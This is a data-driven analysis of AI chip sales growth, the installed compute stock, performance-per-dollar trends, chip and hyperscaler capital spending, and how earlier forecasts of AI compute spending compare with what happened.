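The window since 2022 covers three periods with very different growth rates. Nvidia's sales, measured in H100e, rose only 8% between the second and fourth quarters of 2022. They grew 5.8x over the next four quarters, then 5.3x over the following seven, or about 2.6x a year in that last period.

A fitted line doesn't give these periods equal weight for their length. Its slope is a weighted average of the growth from each quarter to the next, and in a series of n quarters the weight on the k-th step is proportional to

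k × (n − k)

The weight of each quarterly step in the slope is largest in the middle of the series and smallest at the ends. Fourteen quarters give thirteen steps. The four steps that make up 2023's growth are 31% of the steps but get 36% of the weight. The two steps in 2022, when growth was slow, get 8%. As a result, 2023 accounts for almost half of the slope for all designers and more than half for Nvidia.

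The timing of the surge therefore makes the fitted line steeper than the overall growth. Nvidia's quarterly sales rose from 71,000 to 2.37 million H100e in three and a quarter years, or 2.9x a year compounded, but the line fitted to the same data rises 3.3x a year. Both rates are correct. The compound rate depends only on the first and last quarters, while the fitted rate uses every quarter and gives the most weight to growth in the middle of the period.

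### The October 2026 estimate

The newer estimate is that sales have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You published it in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 29 October 2026. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated a week later, gives the same rate as 0.40 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. At that rate, sales would grow tenfold in two and a half years.

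Epoch AI attributes the roughly 6x surge in 2023 to demand for training and inference (running trained models) after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with Nvidia's new H100 supplying most of the capacity. In the January data, sales by all the designers covered rose 5.9x, from 91,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. They more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2023.

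The January estimate of 3.3x a year and the October estimate of 2.5x can both be right because they cover different years. Fitting a line to only the quarters from the start of 2024 in the January data gives 2.7x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.5x to 3.0x. This change of starting date accounts for about 70% of the difference between the two estimates on a logarithmic scale. Newer quarters and revisions to the data account for the rest. Most of the slowdown therefore happened around the end of 2023, not during 2026.

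The October figure is clearly the better measure of the current pace. The January figure is still useful for summarizing how much sales grew over the whole period, but sales have not grown that fast over any stretch of a year or more in the data since 2024.

Epoch AI also found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it was not statistically significant, meaning that a constant growth rate with ordinary quarterly noise could plausibly have produced the same data. The lack of significance is weak evidence that growth was constant, because there are only about ten complete quarters to test. Suppose sales scatter around the trend as much as they did in the January data, and growth fell from 2.8x a year in the first five quarters to 2.2x in the next five. The difference between two separately fitted lines would only just be significant at the 90% level. A slowdown of that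 size would matter a great deal for forecasts, and a smaller one would probably go undetected.

The apparent slowdown could also be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026, so estimates based on Nvidia's revenue don't yet include Rubin chips.

Growth was uneven when the previous generation, Blackwell, arrived. In the January data, total sales grew 21% and 22% in the two quarters before Nvidia sold any Blackwell chips. Growth then rose to 40% and 43% as Blackwell sales began, doubling the compute sold per quarter in half a year. It fell to 12% in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 28% in the third. Growth of 22% a quarter equals 2.2x a year, while doubling in half a year equals 4x a year. A series therefore tends to understate the longer trend if it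 ends just before a new generation goes on sale, and to overstate it if it ends just after.

Blackwell's history makes a lull between chip generations a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't rule out a real slowdown. Sales estimates for Rubin's first few quarters should help distinguish the two. If quarterly growth stays near 20% even as Rubin becomes a large share of sales, a lull will no longer explain the slower growth.

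### How the stock follows sales

When annual sales grow steadily by a factor g, the stock grows by g too and stays at a fixed multiple of the latest year's sales. The size of that multiple comes from adding up past sales. Last year's were 1/g of this year's, those of the year before were 1/g², and so on. If no chips are retired, the total is

stock = this year's sales × (1 + 1/g + 1/g² + …) = this year's sales × g ÷ (g − 1)

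At a steady growth rate of 3.3x a year, the stock is 1.43 times the latest year's sales, and at 2.5x it is 1.67 times. When growth is slower, older chips make up more of the stock. At 2.5x, 60% of the computing power ever sold is less than a year old and 84% is less than two years old. Epoch AI explains that it did not collect older data because the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever.

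After a slowdown, the stock must move from one multiple to the other. In the invented series below, sales have long grown 3.3x a year and reach 100 units in year 1. From year 3, growth slows to 2.5x a year.

| Year | Sales | Growth of sales | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.3x | 143 | 3.3x |
| 2 | 330 | 3.3x | 473 | 3.3x |
| 3 | 825 | 2.5x | 1,298 | 2.74x |
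| 4 | 2,063 | 2.5x | 3,361 | 2.59x |
| 5 | 5,156 | 2.5x | 8,517 | 2.53x |

In year 3, new sales of 825 raise the stock from 473 to 1,298, a 2.74-fold increase. If sales had kept growing 3.3x, they would have been 1,089 and the stock would have reached 1,562. The stock's growth rate falls less than that of sales because the old stock was built up under faster growth and is small compared with the new sales.

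A recurrence describes the adjustment exactly. Let r be the stock divided by the latest year's sales. Each year

new r = 1 + (old r ÷ g)

and the difference between r and its long-run value, g ÷ (g − 1), shrinks by a factor of g. In the example r starts at 1.43, then rises to 1.57, 1.63 and 1.65 on its way to 1.67. With growth this fast the stock adjusts quickly, and after three years its growth rate is within about 1% of the growth rate of sales. If sales grew only 1.2x a year, the same adjustment would take more than a decade.

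The delay can cause forecasting errors. Someone who measured the stock's growth in year 3 and assumed it would continue at 2.74x would expect a stock of about 9,770 in year 5, which is 15% too high. Projecting sales and adding them to the existing stock is safer.

In the January dataset, the running total grew 3.3x in the year to the third quarter of 2025, while quarterly sales grew 2.9x. Growth in the running total has since slowed to about 2.6x in the year to mid-2026. Much of that change is a delayed effect of sales growth slowing after 2023, so the running total alone can make the slowdown in 2026 look sharper than it was.

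### The earlier estimate for Nvidia's chips

The total computing power of the stock of Nvidia's chips has grown an estimated 2.3x a year since 2019, with a 90% interval of 2.2x to 2.5x. The estimate dates from February 2025, before Epoch AI had a model of chip sales. It covers only data-centre chips and measures computing power in 16-bit operations.

Epoch AI started with its database of AI supercomputers, which recorded when each site began operating and what chips it had. These sites accounted for only about 20% of what customers spent on Nvidia's data-centre chips. Epoch AI assumed that the missing sites had the same mix of chips and scaled up the numbers until the spending matched Nvidia's revenue, allowing three months between the sale of a chip and its first use. It then subtracted chips that had probably failed, assuming an average life of five years.

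To get the interval, Epoch AI drew 500 random samples of sites from the database and repeated the calculation for each one, a technique called bootstrapping. This measures how much the result depends on which sites happen to be in the database, but not whether the assumptions are right. Epoch AI tested those separately:

| Assumption changed | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Chip prices fall 10 to 40% a year (main analysis 30%) | 2.3x to 2.4x |
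| Chips start work one or six months after sale | 2.3x to 2.4x |
| Chips last three or nine years on average | 2.3x |
| Largest new site left out of each quarter | 2.4x |
| Data grouped by year, not quarter | 2.1x |

The estimated size of the stock varied much more than its growth rate, from 3 million to 5 million H100e across some of these tests.

This estimate differs from the 3.3x of January 2026 in several ways, and the period covered has the clearest effect. The older series runs from 2019 to 2024, so it includes several years of steadier growth before ChatGPT and none of the growth from Blackwell chips. Its stock grew 2.5x in 2020, 2.4x in 2021 and 2.6x in 2022. Covering only Nvidia matters less, because Nvidia's sales since 2022 also grew about 3.3x a year in the January data.

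However, the two analyses disagree about 2023. In the older series, the stock grew only 1.7x that year, its slowest rate of the period, and then 2.7x in 2024. That series adds about 0.5 million H100e in 2022 and 0.6 million in 2023, while in the January data Nvidia sold 0.27 million in 2022 and 1.1 million in 2023. They differ partly because the older analysis counts chips from when they began operating, and large H100 sites took time to build. It also divided revenue among chip types according to what was running at known sites, which probably assigned too much to A100s.

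The later figures are more believable on this point. Nvidia's revenue from compute rose 3.4x between its 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, and the H100s it was selling by then gave more computing power per dollar than A100s. Together, these facts almost directly imply a large jump in compute sold during 2023.

The older analysis also helps fill in the chips missing from the later running total. It estimates that Nvidia's chips had about 0.33 million H100e of computing power at the end of 2021. That is only 2% of the 16.5 million in the January dataset by September 2025, but it is more than the dataset's total for 2022. Adding it to the running total at both the end of 2022 and September 2025 lowers the stock's growth between those dates from 4.4x a year to 3.3x.

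## How much more computing each dollar buys

The average dollar of chip spending bought about 49% more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025, according to a study that Epoch AI published in August 2026. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much every 1.7 years. The total amount of computing power sold doubles much faster, every nine months.

### Moore's law and price-performance

Moore's law, often credited for cheaper computing, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, a pace that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore settled on in 1975. Transistors are the switches that carry out a chip's arithmetic, so having more of them helps. But price-performance also depends on how designers arrange the transistors, how precise the arithmetic is, how much silicon goes into each chip and what the seller charges.

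Chip architecture can make a large difference even without better transistors. In Epoch AI's hardware data, Nvidia's V100 from 2017 does 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second on its ordinary cores and about 120 trillion on its Tensor Cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step.

Number formats have a similar effect, because halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. To avoid counting a switch to fewer bits as a better chip, Epoch AI's study uses total processing performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules. TPP is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 does about 1 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second or 2 quadrillion 8-bit ones, and its TPP is the same either way.

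Chips have also become larger. The Blackwell chip in Nvidia's GB200 system is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision, but it joins two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so each piece is only about 26% faster than an H100. Nvidia has to pay for the extra silicon, so speed per chip rises faster than speed per dollar.

Finally, sellers can change their margins. If a designer lowers its gross margin from 75% to 70% while its production costs stay the same, the price falls by a sixth and each dollar buys 20% more computing power. Prices can also rise. In August 2026, the newsletter The Signal (2026) relayed a report by The Information that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems were becoming about 17% more expensive. For an unchanged chip, that increase cuts computing power per dollar by about 15%, whether the extra money goes to Nvidia or its suppliers.

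### How Epoch AI calculated the 49%

Epoch AI's formula for each quarter is

performance per dollar = sum of (TPP × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

This is an average weighted by spending. Suppose buyers spend $2.6 billion on 100,000 H100s and $3.7 billion on 100,000 of the Blackwell chips in the GB200. If an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the Blackwell chip scores 1.76, because it has 2.5 times the performance at 1.42 times the price. The average is 1.45, slightly closer to the Blackwell score because buyers spent more on those chips. A chip with an excellent score hardly affects the average if buyers spend little on it.

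The study covers 24 chips over the 12 quarters from 2023 through 2025. Average performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion to 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms gave growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated the interval by bootstrapping, the resampling method it had used for its older Nvidia estimate.

These figures are in constant 2025 dollars. Without the adjustment for inflation, price-performance grew more slowly, by 45% a year, because inflation raised prices. Multiplying growth in price-performance by growth in spending works only if both are adjusted for inflation or neither is.

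Most chips in the study have a single representative price for the whole period, so the result misses later discounts. The H100 and H200 are exceptions, priced at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, those cuts raised their score from 0.80 to 1.00, so the same hardware became 25% better value in under three years.

### Most of the gain came with Blackwell

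The quarterly averages, worked out here from the study's data, show how uneven the growth was:

| Quarter | Performance per dollar (H100 at its 2025 price = 1) | GB200 and GB300 share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | none |
| Q2 2023 | 0.87 | none |
| Q3 2023 | 0.87 | none |
| Q4 2023 | 0.89 | none |
| Q1 2024 | 0.94 | none |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | none |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | none |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
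| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024. By the last quarter of 2025 the rapid growth was nearly over, and performance per dollar rose only about 2% from the previous quarter.

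In early 2023, an H100 gave only 27% more performance per dollar than the A100 it was replacing, so cheaper computing contributed little to the surge in compute sold that year. In early 2025, a GB200 gave 77% more performance per dollar than an H100.

The 49% is an average over roughly one product cycle, including a flat stretch and a steep one, and it depends on how you measure the cycle. Compounding from the first quarter to the last gives 40% a year. Another method compares quarters at the same stage of two chip transitions. The H100 and H200 went from 48% of spending to 86% during 2023, much as Blackwell went from 47% to 79% during 2025. Comparing each quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2023 gives annual growth of 32%, 51%, 62% and 61%.

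Epoch AI's interval of 36% to 66% is about as wide as this spread. The interval is a fair summary of 2023 to 2025, but twelve quarters with one large jump are poor evidence about the next few years. Growth depends as much on how often such jumps happen as on their size, and the series is too short to estimate their frequency.

### Different suppliers, different kinds of price

In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300, according to Epoch AI's data. Much of that gap probably exists because the price of a GB300 includes Nvidia's large margin, while Google pays only Broadcom's smaller margin on its own TPUs. Epoch AI acknowledges that this makes Google's and Amazon's chips look cheaper than they would probably be for an outside buyer.

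The production costs behind Epoch AI's sales estimates make it possible to compare two newer chips with the margins taken out:

| | Nvidia B200 | Google TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price per H100e | $14,800 | $5,200 |
| Production cost per H100e | about $2,600 | $2,000 to $2,400 |

Google pays about a third as much for each unit of computing power as buyers of Nvidia's B200 do, but its chip is only 7 to 22% cheaper to make. The cost estimates are rough, and the B200 price includes some rack equipment. Even so, most of the price difference must come from profit margins rather than better technology.

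The advantage is also smaller once other costs are included. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) cites Google's claim that owning a TPU v7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200 server. Given the two chips' similar 8-bit speeds, the TPU would provide roughly 1.6 times as much computing power per dollar, compared with 2.8 times on purchase price alone. Google's figure depends on its own purchasing terms.

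If buyers move their money from Nvidia to Google, the average therefore rises even if neither company's chips improve. To see how much this affected the 49%, the calculation can be repeated for Nvidia's main chips alone (the A100, H100, H200, H20, GB200 and GB300):

| Change in performance per dollar | All 24 chips | Nvidia's main chips | All chips except the H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | +23% | +11% | +33% |
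| 2024 to 2025 | +91% | +106% | +83% |

Sales of chips from designers other than Nvidia account for about half of the 2024 gain in computing per dollar. Part of that reflects wider coverage, because the sales data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei start only that year. In 2025 these chips slowed the growth slightly. Over all twelve quarters, the fitted trend for Nvidia's chips alone is growth of 48% a year, almost the same as for the whole market, so the mix of suppliers changed when the gains came but had little effect on the trend.

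The last column shows the effect of export policy. Nvidia cut the H20's computing power to meet US rules on sales to China, so the chip delivered only about a third as much performance per dollar as an H100. It accounted for 10% of all spending in 2024 and 3% in 2025. The H20 therefore lowered average performance per dollar more in 2024 than in 2025, which made the 2025 improvement look larger than the progress in unrestricted chips.

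The mix of suppliers may matter more from now on. TPUs probably made up about a fifth of the compute sold in the third quarter of 2026, and their shipments were growing fast. If buyers moved 10% of all spending from chips with the GB300's performance per dollar to chips with the TPU v6e's, the average would rise by about 15%. The gain would be smaller if the new TPU buyers were outside companies paying Google a margin.

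### Gains from 4-bit arithmetic

A chip's TPP is the same in every number format only if halving the bits doubles the speed. Most chips come close to this, but the 4-bit speed of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chip, the B300, is about 3.1 times its 8-bit speed, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). The export rules use a chip's highest TPP in any format. For the B300, that is the 4-bit value, which is about one and a half times the 8-bit value.

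The same thing shows up in the study's score for the GB300, which uses this chip. The GB300 scores 2.33 and the GB200 scores 1.76, even though the two have the same 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's hardware data and the GB300 costs more. Scored on 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 would get about 1.55, making it slightly worse value than the GB200.

By the end of 2025 the GB300 accounted for more than half of all spending, so the choice of number format has a large effect on the trend. Scoring the GB300 at 8 bits instead of 4 lowers the gain in computing per dollar between chips bought in 2024 and those bought in 2025 from 91% to 68%. It also lowers the trend since 2023 from 49% to about 40% a year. Developers whose models work well at 4 bits do get the larger gain. But H100-equivalents measure 8-bit operations, so the 40% figure is the better one to compare with growth in compute sold when that is measured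 in the same unit.

Mixing number formats can inflate growth far more than this. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang, is the claim that Nvidia's AI chips speed up much faster than Moore's law would suggest. In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that the first figure is for 16-bit arithmetic and the second for 4-bit. The second also assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because at least two of every four numbers are zero.

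Moving from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of 4, and sparsity for another factor of 2. Dividing 20,000 by 8 leaves 2,500 trillion operations per second, or about 130 times the P100's speed. That is still growth of 84% a year, compared with 139% in Nvidia's version. Both rates measure speed per chip, though, and a B200 costs several times as much as a P100 did, so speed per dollar has grown more slowly.

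Del Sozzo and colleagues think further cuts in precision as large as the one from 16 bits to 4 are implausible, because few bits are left to remove and lower precision makes a model's results less accurate.

### The longer record

Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. 16-bit speed grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while launch prices rose 15% a year, so performance per dollar grew 41% a year in nominal dollars. The speed of each year's fastest chip grew more quickly, at 69% a year, but its launch price rose 23% a year, so its performance per dollar grew more slowly, at about 38% a year.

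The study gives every chip model equal weight, however many Nvidia sold, so it reflects what Nvidia offered better than what customers bought. It also relies on launch prices, which Nvidia rarely publishes for its top data-centre chips, so the price analysis leaves out about a third of the GPUs.

Some of the growth the study records came from steps that Nvidia can take only once. Chips made before 2016 gained no speed from 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds. Hardware for 16-bit numbers then doubled the speed, and a year later Tensor Cores multiplied it by about four. Together, these steps made chips about eight times faster, which averages out to about 12% a year over 18 years.

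Epoch AI's own long-run trend is slower, partly because Epoch AI treats Tensor Cores as an additional improvement. It finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year across all types of AI accelerator, doubling every 2.3 years. Its dataset includes gaming cards and little-used chips from many companies. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that this gives too much weight to hardware that hardly anyone uses for AI. They are right when the goal is to estimate what a typical AI budget buys, but Epoch AI's wider sample is more useful for describing the industry's technology as a whole.

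Epoch AI found earlier that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year (Rahman, 2024). For leading data-centre chips, it has also measured price differently, by dividing the cost of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. This price includes the connections between chips, which the August 2026 study leaves out.

An older estimate by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, which Epoch AI published in 2022, covers 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. In 32-bit arithmetic, performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. For the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used for machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that part of it came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time. Most of the 470 GPUs were made for graphics, so the estimate is now mainly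 useful as history.

| Estimate | Chips and period | Growth in performance per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2026 | 24 chips weighted by spending, 2023 to 2025 | 49% a year | 1.7 years |
| The same, with the GB300 scored at 8 bits | as above | 40% a year | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre GPUs at launch, 2007 to 2025 | 41% a year | 2.0 years |
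| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | 470 GPUs, 2006 to 2021 | 33% a year | 2.5 years |
| Rahman | AI hardware, to 2024 | about 30% a year | 2.6 years |

Much of the apparent acceleration in the August 2026 estimate comes from differences in measurement. The estimate falls to 45% in nominal dollars, which Del Sozzo and colleagues use, and to about 37% when the GB300 is also scored at 8 bits. That is slightly below the 41% for Nvidia's chips since 2007. There could have been a burst of real progress around Blackwell even if the underlying trend has hardly changed.

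Such trends have long been hard to measure because they vary with the number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of a given amount of computing power took 17 years to fall tenfold for 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years for ordinary 16-bit arithmetic and 5 years for a combined 16-bit multiply-and-add operation. At those rates, computing power per dollar grows by about 15%, 26% and 58% a year. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu thought the last estimate was based on too few chips to be reliable.

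### Peak speed and useful work

All these estimates use peak speeds from specification sheets. A chip reaches its peak only if data arrives from memory fast enough, and memory has improved much more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, grew 23% a year across Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, but only about 8% a year per dollar. A task limited entirely by memory bandwidth would have gained far less from each new generation than the price-performance figures suggest.

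For at least one important kind of work, running AI agents, recent gains have been larger than peak speed suggests. In Jason Li's comparison for Epoch AI, each unit of 8-bit computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips, which Nvidia and its competitors have improved by selling chips in tightly connected racks. The 49% is a reasonable measure of the gain in peak computing power per dollar, but the gain in useful work could be much larger or smaller depending on the task.

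## How much more money is spent on AI chips, and why

Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, five times as much as in 2023. These totals, in 2025 dollars, are sums of the quarterly figures for each chip type in Epoch AI's price-performance study, which gave no annual totals.

| Year | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 38.9 | |
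| 2024 | 22.4 | 26.9 | 32.4 | 38.5 | 120.3 | 3.1x |
| 2025 | 42.0 | 42.9 | 50.9 | 60.1 | 196.0 | 1.6x |

Spending grew 2.2x a year on average over the two years, but much faster in 2024 than in 2025. A line fitted to the logarithm of quarterly spending over the eight quarters since the start of 2024 gives growth of 1.7x a year. Growth paused in the second quarter of 2025, partly because the US government restricted sales of the H20, Nvidia's chip for China. Spending on the H20 fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter to $0.2 billion in the third.

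The 3.1x growth figure for 2024 is probably a little too high, because the 2023 total here seems too low. It leaves out Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and Nvidia's compute revenue alone was as high as that total in the fiscal year that roughly matches 2023, even before adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's compute revenue rose 2.6x in the next fiscal year, so the true growth in chip spending was probably between 2.6x and 3.1x.

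A shift from Nvidia's chips to Google's cheaper TPUs lowers measured spending even if buyers get the same computing power. Google spent about $9 billion on TPU v6e chips in 2025, and the same performance from Nvidia's GB300s would have cost about $23 billion.

### How chip spending differs from capital expenditure

News reports usually give the capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners, rather than their spending on chips. The table's capex figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which uses analysts' average forecasts for years that have not ended.

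| Year | AI chips, worldwide | Growth | Hyperscaler capex | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $39B | | $154B | |
| 2024 | $120B | 3.1x | $241B | 1.6x |
| 2025 | $196B | 1.6x | $416B | 1.7x |
| 2026 | no total yet | | $777B (expected) | 1.9x |
| 2027 | | | about $1,100B (expected) | 1.4x |

Hyperscaler capex was a poor guide to AI chip spending at first. Capex fell slightly in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion, while quarterly chip spending quadrupled between the first quarter and the last. Chips were still a small part of capex, so spending on them could grow quickly without raising the total. World chip spending equaled 25% of hyperscaler capex in 2023 and 50% in 2024. In 2025 the two grew at nearly the same rate.

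Most of the five hyperscalers' capex still doesn't go to AI chips. These companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they also accounted for 71% of that year's chip spending, they spent about $140 billion on chips, a third of their capex. The true share of capex is probably lower, because Google and Amazon pay less for each unit of computing power in their own chips.

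The rest of the money buys servers, networking equipment, buildings and power systems, some of it for ordinary cloud services. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimates that roughly 75% of planned 2026 capex is for AI. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the financing of new computing capacity for Anthropic, which gives a rough idea of how AI spending divides between equipment and buildings. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt for just over one gigawatt of TPU systems. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or about $10.6 billion per gigawatt. The equipment therefore needed about three times as much debt per gigawatt as the buildings, although the full costs could divide differently.

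Chip purchases and capex can also fall in different quarters, because a company starts paying for a building a year or more before it installs the chips. Whether leased equipment counts as capex depends on the definition. A finance lease commits a company to years of payments but takes little cash at signing, so Epoch AI excludes such leases when it compares capex with cash flow and includes them when it measures added capacity. Some chips never appear in hyperscaler capex, such as those in Anthropic's new TPU systems, which a separate company owns and leases to Anthropic.

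Higher capital spending doesn't always buy more computing power. The Federal Reserve (2026) identifies memory, particularly the fast type that AI chips use, as another important cost of the expansion. Samsung and SK Hynix make roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard computer memory. When memory makers raise their prices, a hyperscaler can spend more and get the same number of servers.

### Capital expenditure in 2026

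Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle totaled $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. That is almost as much as in all of 2024. Analysts expect the companies to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

Analysts' consensus forecast for AI capex in 2026 rose by half in six months, from roughly $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July (The Next Web, 2026). The forecasts that Vanguard collected have capex levelling off at $1.1 trillion to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. Since analysts missed so much of the increase in 2026, their forecast of a plateau is weak evidence that growth will stop.

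Epoch AI's data on chip spending end in 2025, but trade data suggest that growth sped up in 2026. Understanding AI found that US imports of large computers, a category that includes most imported GPUs and TPUs, had reached an annual rate of over $500 billion, up from $200 billion a year earlier. Chip spending may have grown by less than the 2.5x these figures imply, because the category also includes other computers and the rest of each server, and because prices have risen.

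The same five companies' capex equalled 1.33% of US GDP in 2025 and 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. Understanding AI notes that this investment is much larger than the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme or the broadband boom that peaked in 2000, and that the closest precedent is railway building after the Civil War. However, some of the money goes to other countries, and many other companies invest in AI within the US.

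One Epoch AI measure covers only investment inside the US. It adds up data-centre construction, networking equipment and the amount by which spending on computers exceeds its 2015–2022 trend, assuming that the extra computers are for AI. By this measure, investment in computing infrastructure rose from 0.7% of US GDP before the boom to 1.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate is too high if companies would have bought more ordinary computers anyway. An earlier figure of nearly 2%, which Fortune (2025) quoted from the business blogger Paul Kedrosky in August 2025, looks too high for that date by either measure.

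None of these percentages is AI's contribution to GDP. US companies import nearly all of their AI chips, and GDP excludes imports.

### What forecasters expected

Forecasters of AI progress have long had to guess how much companies would pay for computing. They call this "willingness to spend", which usually means the most a developer would pay for the computing used in a single training run. Epoch AI describes it as one of three trends, along with better algorithms and cheaper computing, that determine when a given level of training becomes affordable.

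Ajeya Cotra used the idea in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated when a developer could afford enough compute to train an AI system that would transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and other biological benchmarks to judge how much compute the training would need. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's spending assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until 2040. Growth would then slow until a run cost 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, after which spending would grow with GDP, at about 3% a year.

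Tom Davidson separated two things that Cotra had combined. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the equation

spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × share used for that run

He guessed that world spending would double about every three years. The share used for the largest run would roughly triple each year until it reached a limit, and spending on a single run would level off at about 1% of world GDP. This faster growth would begin once companies "woke up" to AI's economic value, which he expected when AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. He based the three-year doubling on the growth of semiconductor revenue, how long it takes to build a chip factory, and the expansion of weapons production in wartime.

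| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, cost of the largest run, 2025 to 2040 | 2 years | 1.4x |
| Davidson, world spending on compute | 3 years | 1.3x |
| AI chip spending, 2023 to 2025 | 10 months | 2.2x |
| AI chip spending, 2024 to 2025 | 17 months | 1.6x |

If world spending on AI chips had grown from its 2023 level at the rate Davidson estimated, doubling every three years, it would have been $62 billion in 2025. The actual figure was more than three times as high. AI chips were still a small part of the semiconductor industry in 2023, so their designers could probably take over factory capacity from other products without waiting for new factories. Customers also paid Nvidia far more for its chips than they cost to make. But Davidson was estimating growth over many years, and spending can't keep growing at its 2025 rate for decades. At that rate, it would pass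 1% of a $100 trillion world economy by 2029.

Cotra's starting figure of $1 billion for a training run by 2025 was closer. Grok 4 is the largest run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate, and its 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 about 32,000 years at half its peak 16-bit speed. If a chip costs $25,000 and lasts four years, that much chip time costs about $200 million. Servers, buildings and electricity could double this to about $400 million, which is still less than Cotra's figure. In 2022, she had already become less confident that a run would cost $1 billion by 2025.

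The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament, who had strong records in general forecasting, were much further off. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which spending had passed by 2023. They expected the cost to double only every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Hadshar found that many had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company might be willing to pay for a very valuable system. Cotra's approach worked better because companies expected much larger returns from AI than they had earned so far.

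With Cotra's own inputs, her forecast for transformative AI had a median of 2050. The superforecasters' median inputs moved it to about 2090, and the biggest single cause was their forecast of slow growth in spending.

### Why buyers spend more

Understanding AI cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that AI revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's annual rate rose from $9 billion at the start of the year to $81 billion in October. The industry total may count some money twice, for instance when a customer pays Anthropic and Anthropic pays a cloud provider.

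Much of the recent growth comes from existing customers using AI more. Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that customers who were already paying in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose eightfold in nine months. In data from Ramp, a payments company, the share of businesses that pay for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July 2026.

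AI providers need more computing power as customers use their models more. An expert in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that an ordinary software company can serve an extra customer at almost no cost, but using an AI model ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Providers with too few chips limit customers' use or send simple questions to smaller models. Revenue can still grow faster than spending on chips if customers pay more for each unit of computing, or if better software lets the same chips do more work.

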